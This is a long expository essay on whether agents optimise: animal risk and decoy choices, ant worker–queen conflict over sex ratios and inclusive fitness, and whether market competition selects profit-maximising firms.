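Risk provides a further test of whether one utility function can explain an animal's choices. According to the energy-budget rule, an animal that expects to get enough food should avoid variable options, while one that expects too little should seek them. Suppose intake over a day follows a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the animal needs *R* to survive the night. Its chance of survival increases with

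*z* = (*m* − *R*)/*s*

Variability lowers *z* when *m* is larger than *R* and raises it when *m* is smaller. An animal that expects 100 units and needs 90 survives 98 percent of the time if *s* is 5 but 69 percent if *s* is 20. If it needs 110, it survives 2 percent of the time when *s* is 5 and 31 percent when *s* is 20.

The juncos switched to the variable food when they were underfed, as the rule predicts, but most later experiments did not match its predictions. In a 2013 review, the biologists Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden concluded that the rule had little empirical support. An animal's choice often depends less on its energy budget than on whether the food varies in amount or in the delay before it arrives. Bateson and Kacelnik (1995) found that starlings strongly preferred a variable delay to a fixed one but weakly avoided a variable amount.

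The researchers had matched the options by averaging each trial's ratio of food to time, including the 41 seconds before the delay began. By this measure, a fixed delay of 20 seconds is as good as an even chance of 2.5 or 61 seconds. But a bird that always took the variable option would get 16 percent less food per minute than one that always took the fixed option, because the long delays take up more of its time.

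Bateson and Kacelnik favor the explanation that a bird remembers a quantity less precisely the larger it is. Its memories of a variable delay then cluster around the short waits, so a wait recalled at random is often short and the option seems good. The same distortion makes an option with variable amounts seem small. This explains both results without reference to how much food the bird needs.

People may follow the energy-budget rule more closely. *Foraging in a non-foraging task* describes a game in which players must earn a minimum number of points to survive. The best policy is to accept more gambles when the environment is poor, and the study found that this survival model explained how people's attitudes to risk changed. Perhaps people understand a survival threshold when someone explains it to them, whereas a starling can learn the rules only by playing.

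Selection need not favor expected utility if individuals share a risk. For example, a safe option might yield 1.8 offspring on average, and a gamble 1 or 3 with equal probability. If each individual's luck is independent, a large population of gamblers doubles every generation and outgrows the safe type. If good and bad years affect all gamblers together, their numbers triple in a good year and stay the same in a bad one. Over two generations, one good and one bad, they grow by a factor of 3, compared with 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 for the safe type, so the safe type outgrows them. The odds for any one individual are the same in both cases. Robson and Robalino cite recent laboratory experiments in which people distinguished between the two kinds of risk, even though they shared the risk only with others in the session.

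### An option that carries information

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston's work on circular choices also shows how a decoy can rightly change a decision. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, their argument assumes that an animal's current options are a guide to those it will have soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle than the others.

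A simplified example shows why both premises matter. A forager has 10 minutes left and can start with one item, then search for others in any remaining time. Item A provides 10 units of energy and takes all 10 minutes. Item B provides 4 and takes 2 minutes. Item C provides 3 and also takes 2 minutes, so it is always worse than B. Half of all places are rich, where a forager gains 1.2 units per minute of searching, and the other half are poor, where it gains 0.2. Item C grows in 80 percent of rich places and 20 percent of poor ones.

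If C is present, the place is rich with probability 0.8, and the forager can expect 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1 unit per minute. If C is absent, the probabilities are reversed and the forager can expect 0.4 units per minute.

| First item | Total if C is absent | Total if C is present |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 + 8 × 0.4 = 7.2 | 4 + 8 × 1 = 12 |
| C | not available | 3 + 8 × 1 = 11 |

The best forager takes A when C is absent and B when C is present, although it never eats C first. In a laboratory where the presence of C does not predict later food, an animal with this evolved response would still switch from A to B when C was added, and the experimenter would record a violation of independence.

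This defends the ideal agent model, but redescribing the options can remove any inconsistency. For example, "soup when there is fish" and "soup when there is no fish" can count as different dishes. If such redescriptions are always allowed, any pattern of choices fits a consistent ranking, so the model rules out nothing.

This explanation can be tested. If A and B took equally long to handle, C's presence would raise the totals for both by the same amount and could not change the choice between them. A decoy effect between such options would therefore need another explanation. The effect should also weaken if animals learn that C predicts nothing, and reverse if they learn that C is a sign of a poor place. Latty suggested a similar test to Nature News, in which animals would be trained on items that differ in how likely they are to disappear and return. Such experiments would be more informative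 than further demonstrations that some animal is inconsistent.

*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* presents a different model, in which a decoy is useful even when all the options will remain available. The chooser can judge values only imprecisely, so seeing that one option clearly beats the decoy is some evidence that the option is good. The model could explain the usual human bias, but at least in this simple form, it does not explain the hummingbirds' preferences, which moved in the opposite direction.

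Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, did test an explanation of this general kind. Starlings chose between options that led to food with different probabilities after a delay. They preferred the option less likely to lead to food if they learned straight after choosing it whether food was coming, even though they couldn't use the information. In the wild, a predator that learns early that its prey will escape can give up and hunt something else. If this is why the birds value information, the information should matter less when it arrives too late to save time. The preference disappeared when the information came just before the outcome. This is good evidence that an apparently irrational preference reflects a rule that works in nature.

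*Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions* makes a weaker case. Mice foraged differently when there was food they could not reach, which the study suggests is an evolved response to a missed opportunity. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the response helps mice in nature.

### Colonies that choose better than their members

A group can also be consistent when its members are not. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt studied how *Temnothorax* ants, which prefer dark nests with narrow entrances, choose where to live. They offered the ants two nests, one darker and the other with a narrower entrance, and added a third, worse nest as a decoy. The decoy changed the preferences of ants that chose alone, but not those of whole colonies.

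The likely reason is that few ants in a colony compare nests. A single ant has to visit every site, and its judgment of one affects its judgment of the next. In a colony, most scouts visit only one site, and they recruit nestmates to it faster if it is good. The better site therefore gains ants more quickly, and the colony moves there once enough have gathered. A poor third site attracts few recruits, so it has little effect on the choice between the other two.

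*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes *Temnothorax* colonies as immune to such inconsistency only in some situations, and stresses the role of positive feedback, in which recruits bring in further recruits. This feedback can turn a small difference in quality into a clear decision, but it can also amplify an early lead gained by chance. Still, an ideal agent model of house-hunting fits the colony better than the individual ant, even though colony members can have conflicting genetic interests in other matters.

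## Ant colonies and genes in conflict

When a *Temnothorax* colony moves to a new nest, every ant benefits if the nest is good. The ants' interests diverge when the colony raises young queens and males, which leave to mate and are the only members that can found or father new colonies. In many species, one mother queen lays the eggs and her daughters, the workers, feed the brood. The mother and the workers would do best with different proportions of young queens and males, so anyone modeling the colony as an idealized agent has to specify whose goal it pursues.

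A worker ant that never breeds can still pass on her genes by helping relatives who carry copies of them. In 1964 Hamilton proposed a measure that counts this help, called inclusive fitness. An individual's inclusive fitness is its own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, each weighted by relatedness, *r*. Relatedness is the probability that the relative carries a copy of any given gene of the individual's. Selection favors helping a relative if *r* times the gain in the relative's reproduction exceeds the loss in the helper's own.

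### Three quarters and one quarter

As in fig wasps, males come from unfertilized eggs. A male has only one set of genes, so all his sperm are identical. A given gene in a worker came from her father with probability 1/2, in which case every full sister has it too. If it came from her mother, a sister has it with probability 1/2. A brother has no father and can share only the mother's genes. The worker's relatedness is therefore

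sisters: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

brothers: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

The mother queen is related to her sons and daughters equally, by 1/2.

Trivers and Hare (1976), in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, worked out what this implies for the brood. Suppose the colonies in a population spend a total of *F* on young queens and *M* on males, and each young queen mates once. The males share those matings, so food spent on males yields *F*/*M* times as many matings as the same amount spent on queens. Whoever controls the spending has nothing to gain from a change when

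*r*(females) = *r*(males) × *F*/*M*

*F*/*M* should be 1 for the mother and (3/4)/(1/4) = 3 for the workers. At three to one, each unit invested in males brings three times as many matings as a unit invested in females, which makes up for the workers' lower relatedness to their brothers. But the mother would then gain by raising more sons.

The prediction assumes that the queen mated only once, that brothers do not compete for mates, and that workers lay no eggs. In some species workers lay unfertilized eggs, which become males. The workers then favor a ratio closer to one to one, because they are more closely related to their own sons and nephews than to their brothers.

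### Weighing queens and males

Trivers and Hare tested the prediction by multiplying the number of young queens and males in excavated nests by their dry weights.

| Group | Who rears the brood | Predicted ratio, females to males | Average ratio by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 ant species with one queen per colony | The queen's daughters | 3 | 3.45 |
| 2 slave-making ant species | Captured workers of other species | 1 | 1.00 |
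| Solitary bees and wasps in natural nests | The mother | 1 | 1.07 |
| 9 termite species | Workers equally related to both sexes | 1 | 1.62 |

The slave-making ant *Leptothorax duloticus* mostly captures workers of a species that, in its own nests, raises about three times as much weight in queens as in males. In the slave-makers' nest, these workers are unrelated to the brood and gain nothing from raising either sex. The ratio by weight there is close to the one the slave-making queen should favor.

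The average of 3.45 is less impressive than it looks because the species ranged from 1.57 to 8.88 and weight overstates the resources needed to raise a queen. In the one species with good measurements, raising a female took about three quarters of the resources estimated from her weight. That correction would lower the average to about 2.6.

Alexander and Sherman (1977), in *Local Mate Competition and Parental Investment in Social Insects*, argued that the workers might not be in control. If brothers compete for mates, as in fig wasps, even the mother should favor daughters. This could explain the female bias in some solitary species and termites, as well as ratios well above three, which worker control cannot explain. It does not readily explain the slave-makers, but that evidence comes from only two species. Comparing species could not show which explanation was right, because species differ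 in too many other ways.

### The colony as a single agent

The biologist Edward O. Wilson and the mathematician Martin Nowak proposed a rival model in which the colony is one agent whose goal is to produce as many future parents as possible. Young queens in these species are much heavier than males because they live on stored fat while founding a nest. If a colony put equal resources into both sexes, it would raise more males than queens, and some males would never mate. In this model, the colony does best with equal numbers, which means putting more resources into queens, and the interests of the mother and workers don't conflict.

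Bourke (2015) replied in *Sex investment ratios in eusocial Hymenoptera support inclusive fitness theory* that selection does not maximize the number of offspring that mate, even in solitary animals. Suppose a daughter costs 2 units of food, a son costs 1, and every mother has 300 units. If each mother raises 100 daughters and 100 sons, all 200 mate. But a mother who raises 300 sons can expect 300 matings, because the population still has one female for every male. Mothers who favor sons therefore spread until the population spends equally on both sexes. The average mother then has 75 daughters and 150 sons. Half of the sons never mate, so only 150 of her offspring do, down from 200.

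At this point no mother can do better by changing her mix of sons and daughters. A mother who raises only daughters has 150 matings, and so does one who raises only sons, since each son now averages half a mating. Like the trees that compete for light, the mothers end up worse off on average even though selection favored the better variant at each step. This happens because a variant changes the conditions for all of them as it spreads.

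### Colonies that differ in relatedness

A better test compares colonies within one species. If a queen mates with two males who father equal numbers of workers, half of a worker's sisters are full sisters and half are half-sisters, related to her by 1/4. The worker's average relatedness to her sisters falls to 1/2, while her relatedness to her brothers stays at 1/4, so workers in such a colony favor sisters over brothers two to one.

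In 1990 and 1991 the biologists Jacobus Boomsma and Alan Grafen showed that in a population containing both kinds of colony, each kind should specialize in raising one sex. Suppose the population as a whole puts 2.5 times as many resources into queens as into males. A unit of resources put into brothers is then worth 2.5 × 1/4 = 0.625 to any worker. A unit put into sisters is worth 0.75 where the queen mated once and 0.5 where she mated twice. Workers should therefore raise only queens if their mother mated once and only males if she mated twice.

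Sundstrom (1994), in *Sex-ratio bias, relatedness asymmetry and queen mating frequency in ants*, found this pattern in a Finnish population of *Formica truncorum*. Most colonies raised mostly one sex, and those whose queen had mated several times raised a significantly greater proportion of males than those whose queen had mated once. Bourke points out that Wilson and Nowak's model can't explain this, because queens start colonies in the same way however often they mate. Control by the queen can't explain it either, because she is equally related to her sons and daughters whether she mates once or several times.

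Other studies identified what the workers do. Sundstrom, Chapuisat and Keller (1996), in *Conditional manipulation of sex ratios by ant workers*, compared eggs with later brood in a related species and found that workers eliminated males if their queen had mated once but not if she had mated several times. *Ant workers selfishly bias sex ratios by manipulating female development* reports on another ant, in which some colonies have one queen and others have several. Workers raised mainly queens in single-queen colonies, where they were relatively more closely related to females, and mainly males in colonies with several queens.

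Meunier, West and Chapuisat (2008), in *Split sex ratios in the social Hymenoptera*, measured how much of the variation in sex ratio among colonies the theory explains. It explained 20.9 percent across seven species of ants and bees in which the queen's matings or her replacement by a daughter altered relatedness, ranging from almost none in the black garden ant to about 60 percent in one sweat bee. In 15 species with varying numbers of queens, queen number explained 5 percent, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished.

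Relatedness explains about a fifth of the variation, which is a lot for ecology and evolution, where the average is 3.6 percent. But the theory predicts that colonies will specialize almost completely according to relatedness, so relatedness should explain much more. Meunier and colleagues also found no significant tendency for workers to adjust more when relatedness varied more, although they had so few species that they could easily have missed one. There is therefore strong evidence that workers in some species bias the brood in the predicted direction, but only weak evidence that they reach the predicted optimum.

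### When the queen prevails

Some of the remaining variation comes from queens. Rosset and Chapuisat (2006), in *Sex Allocation Conflict in Ants*, studied the Alpine silver ant, *Formica selysi*. Most of its colonies also specialized in one sex, and the share of unfertilized eggs predicted which one, though relatedness did not. Workers cannot raise sisters from unfertilized eggs, which made up 99 percent of the queens' eggs in colonies that raised males and 9 percent in colonies that raised females.

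The workers had some influence, since the proportion of females rose between egg and pupa, probably because the workers destroyed some of the males. The population as a whole invested 1.36 times as much in females as in males. The mothers should have favored a ratio of 1, and the workers, given their measured relatedness, a ratio of 1.87. Females received 58 percent of the investment, halfway between the 50 percent the mothers should have favored and the workers' 65 percent.

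Rosset and Chapuisat suggest that timing affects whether the queen or the workers prevail. If a colony raises workers and young queens at the same time, the mother has to lay many fertilized eggs, and the workers may be able to turn more of them into queens. Silver ants raise young queens and males in spring and workers later, so the mother can withhold fertilized eggs in spring. Queens probably have less control when a colony has several of them, because a queen who lays eggs of the sex the workers prefer will have more of her eggs reared.

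Genes may also determine which sex a colony raises. In *Linked supergenes underlie split sex ratio and social organization in an ant*, Lagunas-Robles, Purcell and Brelsford (2021) studied a supergene, a large block of genes inherited together, in *Formica glacialis*. They found one version in 31 of 34 colonies that raised queens but in only 4 of 34 that raised males. This association does not show how the supergene acts, but it is hard to reconcile with workers choosing the sex ratio according to relatedness alone.

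### A gene that kills eggs

Conflict can also occur inside a single ant. The silver ant has a supergene with two versions, M and P, and every queen in a colony with several queens carries at least one P. *Maternal effect killing by a supergene controlling ant social organization* (Avril, Purcell and colleagues, 2020) reports that when a queen has one copy of each, all her eggs that do not inherit P fail to hatch, so she loses half her offspring.

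If she lays 100 eggs, about 50 inherit P whether or not the others die. Killing the others, which carry only M, raises P's share of the next generation without directly creating extra copies of P, and the survivors may get some of the food that the dead would have eaten. Selection can therefore favor P even though a queen would leave more offspring if all her eggs hatched. *A supergene controlling social structure in Alpine ants also affects the dispersal ability and fecundity of each sex* puts the supergene's age at about 30 million years, so selection has had plenty of time to remove it.

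P also affects workers. De Gasperin, Blacher and colleagues (2025), in *Supergene regulation of ant social organization*, paired small laboratory colonies that had one queen each. Colonies were more likely to merge and keep both queens if their workers had inherited P from their father, even when their mother had no copy. A model of the founding queen as an agent would not capture this, because the workers' behavior depends on a gene she does not have.

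### Grafen's proofs

Grafen has tried to show in general that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness. He links equations for how gene frequencies change to a model of an agent that picks the best of its options. If every individual picks the option with the highest inclusive fitness, selection changes no gene's frequency and no new variant can spread. Conversely, if frequencies are not changing and no possible variant could spread, every individual is picking its best option. The sickle-cell gene is consistent with this result, because a mutation that gave the protection without the anemia could still spread.

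The proofs need several conditions:

- The effects of social behavior have to add up, so that an act brings a relative the same benefit whatever others do. If two ants can drag a beetle home together but neither can move it alone, the benefit of one ant's effort depends on the other's.
- Inheritance has to be fair, so that an offspring's survival does not depend on which of its mother's two gene copies it happened to get. The P supergene violates this.
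- Individuals in the same situation need to have the same options.

Even then, the proofs describe a population that no variant can invade, but do not show that real populations reach that state. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha examined Grafen's program and older attempts to show that selection maximizes fitness. According to a review by the philosopher Robert Wilson, Okasha concluded that all of them rest on restrictive assumptions, so biologists have to justify the approach with evidence rather than theory, a view close to Birch's.

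### Parts that share a purpose

Okasha's condition for treating something as an agent is "unity of purpose", which means its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. One of his examples is a plant whose mitochondria, the structures that supply its cells with energy, carry genes that stop it from making pollen. Plants inherit mitochondria only through seeds, so these genes lose nothing when pollen production stops, and they spread if the plant makes more seeds instead. Male sterility helps the mitochondrial genes but not the plant's other genes, so it makes no sense as a goal of the plant. Groups have unity of purpose only if their members' selfish interests do not undermine it, and firms with competing departments face the same problem.

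Robert Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. He argues that people with conflicting desires still count as agents, and that one could say the plant "tolerates" its sterility. His first point is right, but the second makes the model too easy to defend, since an organism could be said to tolerate anything that harms it. It seems better to apply Okasha's condition to one trait at a time. An ant colony is united enough to be modeled as an agent when it chooses a nest, but often too divided when it allocates food between the sexes.

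The biologist Andy Gardner rejected Okasha's doubts about the theory. According to *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit 2021), Gardner argued that a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher identifies the organism as the agent and maximizing fitness as its goal, and Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Okasha has the better argument, because the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes directly from selection and leaves out the effect of changing conditions. In the example with 300 units of food, selection favors sons at every step, yet the average mother ends up with fewer offspring that mate.

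Gardner also argued that scientific concepts are justified by their usefulness, not their philosophical tidiness. The ant studies support him, although the useful model has two agents instead of one. In *Worker-queen conflict and the evolution of social insects*, Oster, Eshel and Cohen calculated the best investment for queens and for workers separately, and proposed using the results to work out who controls a colony. Trivers and Hare also treated the sex ratio as a measure of each side's power. Without these two optima, biologists would have had little reason to compare the sex of eggs with that of pupae, or to expect workers to kill their brothers in some colonies and spare them in others.

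A model with two optima is also easier to fit, because any ratio between them can be interpreted as a compromise. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of who controls what, such as Rosset and Chapuisat's egg counts. In the basic model, the mother should favor investing 50 percent in queens and the workers 75 percent, so ratios outside that range still count against the model. All five bumblebee species in Trivers and Hare's data invested more in queens than in males, but *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* cites a later survey of 11 bumblebee populations in which the median share for queens was only 32 percent. Conflict between the mother and the workers cannot by itself explain a median that low.

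## Whether competition leaves only firms that maximize profit

Firms don't reproduce, so the market selection hypothesis needs a substitute for inheritance. Economists have proposed two: profitable firms reinvest their earnings and grow, and other firms copy them. Defenders of the hypothesis rely on one or both, and some make much stronger claims than others.

### Lucky survivors and maximizers

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximize profit" does not tell a manager what to do under uncertainty. Each choice has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. If one choice has a higher average profit but a greater risk of a large loss, neither it nor the safer choice is simply the most profitable. A firm survives by actually making a profit, whether through skill or luck, and for that it only has to do better than the competitors it has.

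Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later. Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he has kept his workforce as it was. Firms that happen to use less labor will then have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will end up using less labor. As with the ship and its fuel bill, this predicts only the direction of the change.

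Long survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A business that has lasted a century may have been just as lucky, and nobody can tell without knowing how many businesses started.

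Alchian compared imitation to heredity, and innovation, including mistakes in copying, to mutation. He doubted that imitation and innovation would lead firms to an optimum. A firm that accepts only immediate improvements can get stuck, like a nearsighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. And if conditions change between attempts, a firm can't tell which attempt was better.

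Friedman argued in his 1953 essay that a firm will prosper and expand if its behavior happens to match informed profit maximization, even if habit or chance determines what it does. Otherwise it will lose resources and need outside money to continue. He concluded that economists may assume maximization because it sums up the conditions for survival. Stephen Enke had made a similar but narrower claim in 1951, limited to firms in active competition (Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*).

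According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), mainstream economists value Alchian's article as a defense of maximization, while evolutionary economists claim it as a founding text. The evolutionary economists have the better claim, since Alchian warned that an economist who expects firms to converge on the optimum may be "pushing his luck too far."

### Penrose, Koopmans and Winter

The economist Edith Penrose attacked the biological analogy in 1952. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she objected that the analogy leaves out intention, even though the deliberate pursuit of profit explains much of what businesspeople do. She also thought it made the growth of large firms look natural and inevitable. Her example was John D. Rockefeller's comparison of a big business to a prize rose, which can only be grown by sacrificing the buds around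 it.

The complaint about Rockefeller is about how people use the argument, not whether it is sound. Her point about intention does not refute Alchian either, because he accepted that people act on purpose and said only that the argument did not require it. But intention does affect what the model can predict, much as it did for the salmon and the turtle hunters. Managers who pursue profit deliberately may respond to a new tax within months. If selection alone keeps firms near the optimum, there will be no response until enough of them have shrunk or failed.

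Tjalling Koopmans made a more damaging objection in 1957, which *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley 2002) quotes. He wrote that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, economists should put selection itself into their models, because it implies maximization only in certain circumstances.

Sidney Winter analyzed firms that grow by reinvesting their earnings in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), and he returned to the subject in a 1982 book with Richard Nelson. In Nelson and Winter's model, prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology, so one way of running a firm is always the most profitable, and the firms that use it take over. Nelson and Winter also saw that this result is weak because the most profitable behavior may depend on market conditions, which change as some firms grow and others shrink.

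### How long it takes

Even with fixed prices, selection among firms can be very slow. Suppose two firms start with equal shares of a market and reinvest everything they earn. One earns 5 percent a year on its capital and the other 3 percent. If market shares follow capital, the weaker firm's share after *t* years is

1 / (1 + (1.05/1.03)^*t*)

| Years | Weaker firm's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
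| 10 | 45% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 239 | 1% |

A better firm that enters with 1 percent of the market needs 239 years to match its rival's share and another 239 to reduce that rival to 1 percent. No industry stays the same for two centuries, whereas the bacteria on glycerol reached their plateau in 40 days, under conditions that the experimenters held constant.

How quickly the weaker firm loses market share depends mainly on the gap between the two growth rates. If the weaker firm loses 5 percent a year instead of earning 3, it falls to 1 percent of the market in 46 years. If both firms pay out half their profits, the fall takes about 470 years instead of the original 239. If the better firm raises enough outside investment to grow by 20 percent a year, the fall takes only 30 years.

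Tougher competition can also help remove weaker firms without widening the profit gap. If prices fall until the better firm earns 1 percent and the weaker one loses 1 percent, the gap is still two percentage points, but the weaker firm now depends on its savings or on lenders, who are unlikely to fund its losses for two centuries. Imitation can close the gap without any firm leaving, as happened among car dealers.

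Luck slows selection. Suppose each firm's return varies independently from year to year around its average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. After ten years, the firm with the lower average return still has about a one in three chance of being the larger.

The example also shows that selection favors the firm that grows fastest, whereas economic theory assumes that firms maximize profit. A firm's growth depends on how much of its profit it keeps. If the owners of the more profitable firm take out more than 40 percent of its profit, it grows by less than 3 percent a year, and the less profitable firm takes over the market.

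### When growing firms change prices

Blume and Easley's 2002 paper takes up Koopmans's challenge by letting prices respond to what firms produce. In their first model each firm has one owner, who divides its revenue between personal consumption and buying inputs for the next period. A firm that makes the most of its capital eventually drives out one that doesn't, provided that

- both owners are equally patient, meaning that they discount future consumption at the same rate;
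- the maximizer's return is never lower than the other's, and keeps exceeding it by at least some fixed proportion from time to time;
- the other firm doesn't earn rising returns as it invests more;
- neither firm can raise money from outside.

This supports part of Friedman's claim, but the result depends on each condition. A patient owner of an inferior firm can outlast an impatient owner of a superior one. If two firms are each the only maker of a good that people need, neither can drive the other out, however badly the other is run, because a good's price would rise without limit as its supply disappeared.

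Even if only maximizers survive, the market may not behave as the standard equilibrium model predicts. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two firms use the same input to make two goods that consumers like to have together, say, cups and saucers. One firm makes mostly cups and the other mostly saucers, and production takes one period. If the cup maker has too much capital, it produces too many cups, their price collapses and it makes a loss. The saucer maker earns a large profit and expands, so next period there are too many saucers.

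These swings die out if consumers are fairly willing to substitute one good for the other. They persist if a 1 percent rise in the relative price of cups reduces the ratio of cups to saucers that people buy by less than about 0.4 percent. If the reduction is a third of a percent, the cup maker's share of the capital in the model alternates between 36 percent and 79 percent from one period to the next. In the competitive equilibrium, it would stay at 54 percent. Both firms do the best they can with the capital they have, so there is no worse firm for selection to remove, but consumers never get the right mix of goods.

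A second example, with four firms, is worse for the hypothesis. The table shows what each firm produces from one unit of input. The last column shows how a price swing affects a firm that starts with capital of 1 and reinvests everything. A unit of input costs 1 throughout. Cups sell for 2 and saucers for 0.2 in the first period, and the cup and saucer prices then swap.

| Firm | Cups | Saucers | Capital after the swing |
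|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.08 |

Firms 3 and 4 are inefficient, because the right combination of firms 1 and 2 makes more of both goods from the same input. For example, 0.3 units of input in firm 1 and 0.7 in firm 2 yield 0.335 cups and 0.73 saucers, more of each than firm 4 makes. But the specialists lose heavily when prices swing. Firm 1 doubles its capital in the first period and loses 60 percent of it in the second, while firm 4 loses a little and then gains more than it lost.

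In Blume and Easley's simulations, if consumers are unwilling enough to substitute, only firms 3 and 4 survive. An entrepreneur who brings firm 1's technology into such a market can lose everything, even if they start with a third of all the capital. If firms 1 and 2 merged and divided their capital sensibly, the merged firm would drive out firms 3 and 4.

These constructed examples refute the general claim that competition among firms is enough to make a market efficient, and they confirm Nelson and Winter's suspicion that the most profitable behavior changes with the market. They don't show that real industries are full of inefficient survivors, and the second example works only if consumers hardly substitute at all.

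### Money from outside

Friedman conceded that outside money can keep an unprofitable firm in business. If all investors forecast returns correctly, they fund the best firms, and bad firms never open, so selection has none to eliminate. If some investors are wrong, the fate of bad firms depends on how selection among traders affects those investors.

Blume and Easley add a third firm to the market for cups and saucers, which makes 20 percent less of everything than the saucer maker does from the same input. One investor always expects the prices of the efficient equilibrium. The second has mistaken beliefs and puts 87.5 percent of his savings into the cup maker and the rest into the third firm. The first investor ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with more than about 99.94 percent of it. Otherwise the second investor keeps a substantial share, and the third firm stays open.

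This happens because the sensible investor's forecasts are right only when everyone else's are. When a deluded investor is in the market, the sensible one puts too little into the cup maker, which therefore earns an unusually high return. The deluded investor has most of his money in the cup maker, and at first his gains there more than make up for his losses on the inferior firm.

The result depends on the investment rule that Blume and Easley chose for the sensible investor. They note that he can win from any starting point under other rules. In their examples, an investor who also forecasts the effects of other people's mistakes always drives out those who fund bad firms. But they object that assuming such an investor begs the question, since he would need to know how everyone else in the economy will behave. This objection to Friedman seems fair, because he offered selection as a reason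 to believe in maximization without assuming great foresight.

### Paying dividends and staying alive

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, add risk and reach a conclusion even less favorable to Friedman. A firm in their model holds cash, earns an uncertain amount, pays dividends, and fails if its cash runs out. They define profit as the expected discounted sum of the firm's dividends rather than its earnings, because a firm that maximized expected earnings would never pay its investors anything.

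A firm that maximizes profit in this sense keeps its cash up to a certain ceiling and pays out everything above it as dividends. Extra cash protects the firm against failure, but each additional dollar protects it less, and eventually a dollar is worth more to investors as a dividend. Because the firm's cash never exceeds the ceiling, a run of losses is certain to use it all up in finite time, and the firm will fail.

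Now suppose the firm pays a steady amount *w* each year instead. If it starts with cash *y* and its yearly earnings have mean *m* and variance *s*, it survives forever with probability

1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)

as long as *w* is less than *m*. Its cash tends to grow, so a fatal run of losses becomes less and less likely.

For example, suppose average earnings are $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and investors discount the future at 5 percent a year. The best ceiling is then about $84 million. A firm that starts at the ceiling and maximizes profit is certain to fail eventually, and lasts about 120 years on average. A firm that starts with the same cash but pays investors $5 million a year has an 88 percent chance of surviving forever. However, its future dividends are worth less than $100 million today, compared with $200 million for the profit-maximizing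 firm.

Dutta and Radner argue that the second firm could still attract investors, because a firm only has to offer the market rate of return. An unusually productive firm can offer that rate without maximizing profit, and save what it earns above it. If new firms of both kinds keep entering, the number of non-maximizers that survive forever grows, while maximizers enter and eventually fail, so the maximizers' share of all living firms tends toward zero. But if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, competition for funds leaves only firms that maximize profit.

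The model leaves out takeovers, although a firm with a lot of idle cash is an attractive target. It also assumes that a firm can't raise new money cheaply after a run of losses, but Dutta and Radner argue that rising refinancing costs would lead to the same conclusion. Most firms close or merge long before the 120 years in the example, so we can infer little from the certainty of eventual failure about how many of today's firms maximize profit. The model does show that a long life is poor evidence of maximization, since the policy that gives a firm the best chance of surviving is to pay its investors nothing.

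### Blind firms that reach the optimum

Selection can still produce profit maximizers when firms have no foresight. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) proves this for an industry whose firms sell similar but not identical products. One firm enters each period, whether or not there are profits to be made. It draws its output at random, never changes it, and leaves when its accumulated losses exceed accumulated profits. In the long run nearly all survivors have the best technology, face the most favorable demand and produce almost exactly the output that maximizes their profit.

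The proof requires each firm to be tiny compared with the market, entry to be cheap and new firms to keep arriving forever. Every possible output then turns up repeatedly, and better firms enter and lower prices until only firms at the optimum break even. Similarly, nearly every one-letter mutation arises several times in a flask of bacteria. Luo's firms also face steady demand and never pay dividends, so they avoid the problem that Dutta and Radner describe. A street of food stalls might come close to these conditions, but an industry with three large manufacturers and a billion-dollar cost of entry does not, so Friedman's argument is weaker there.

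### Which plants close

The theories disagree about whether firms near the optimum survive, but most assume that losing money makes a firm more likely to close. Even this assumption is hard to test because researchers usually measure productivity by revenue, which depends on price as well as efficiency. Suppose one concrete plant makes 110 loads and sells them for $90 each, while another uses the same inputs to make 100 loads and sells them for $100 each. The first plant is 10 percent more efficient but takes in $9,900, slightly less than the second plant's $10,000.

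Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated the two in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), using American factories whose products are uniform enough to count, such as ready-mixed concrete. More efficient plants tended to charge lower prices, so measures based on revenue had understated their advantage. Efficiency and strong demand each made a plant less likely to close, but demand mattered more. Closures therefore track profitability more closely than efficiency. An inefficient plant with loyal customers or no nearby rivals can outlast an efficient plant without those advantages.

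This is good evidence that selection acts on firms in the expected direction. But it isn't evidence that the survivors maximize profit, because a plant with strong demand can stay open while earning much less than it could.

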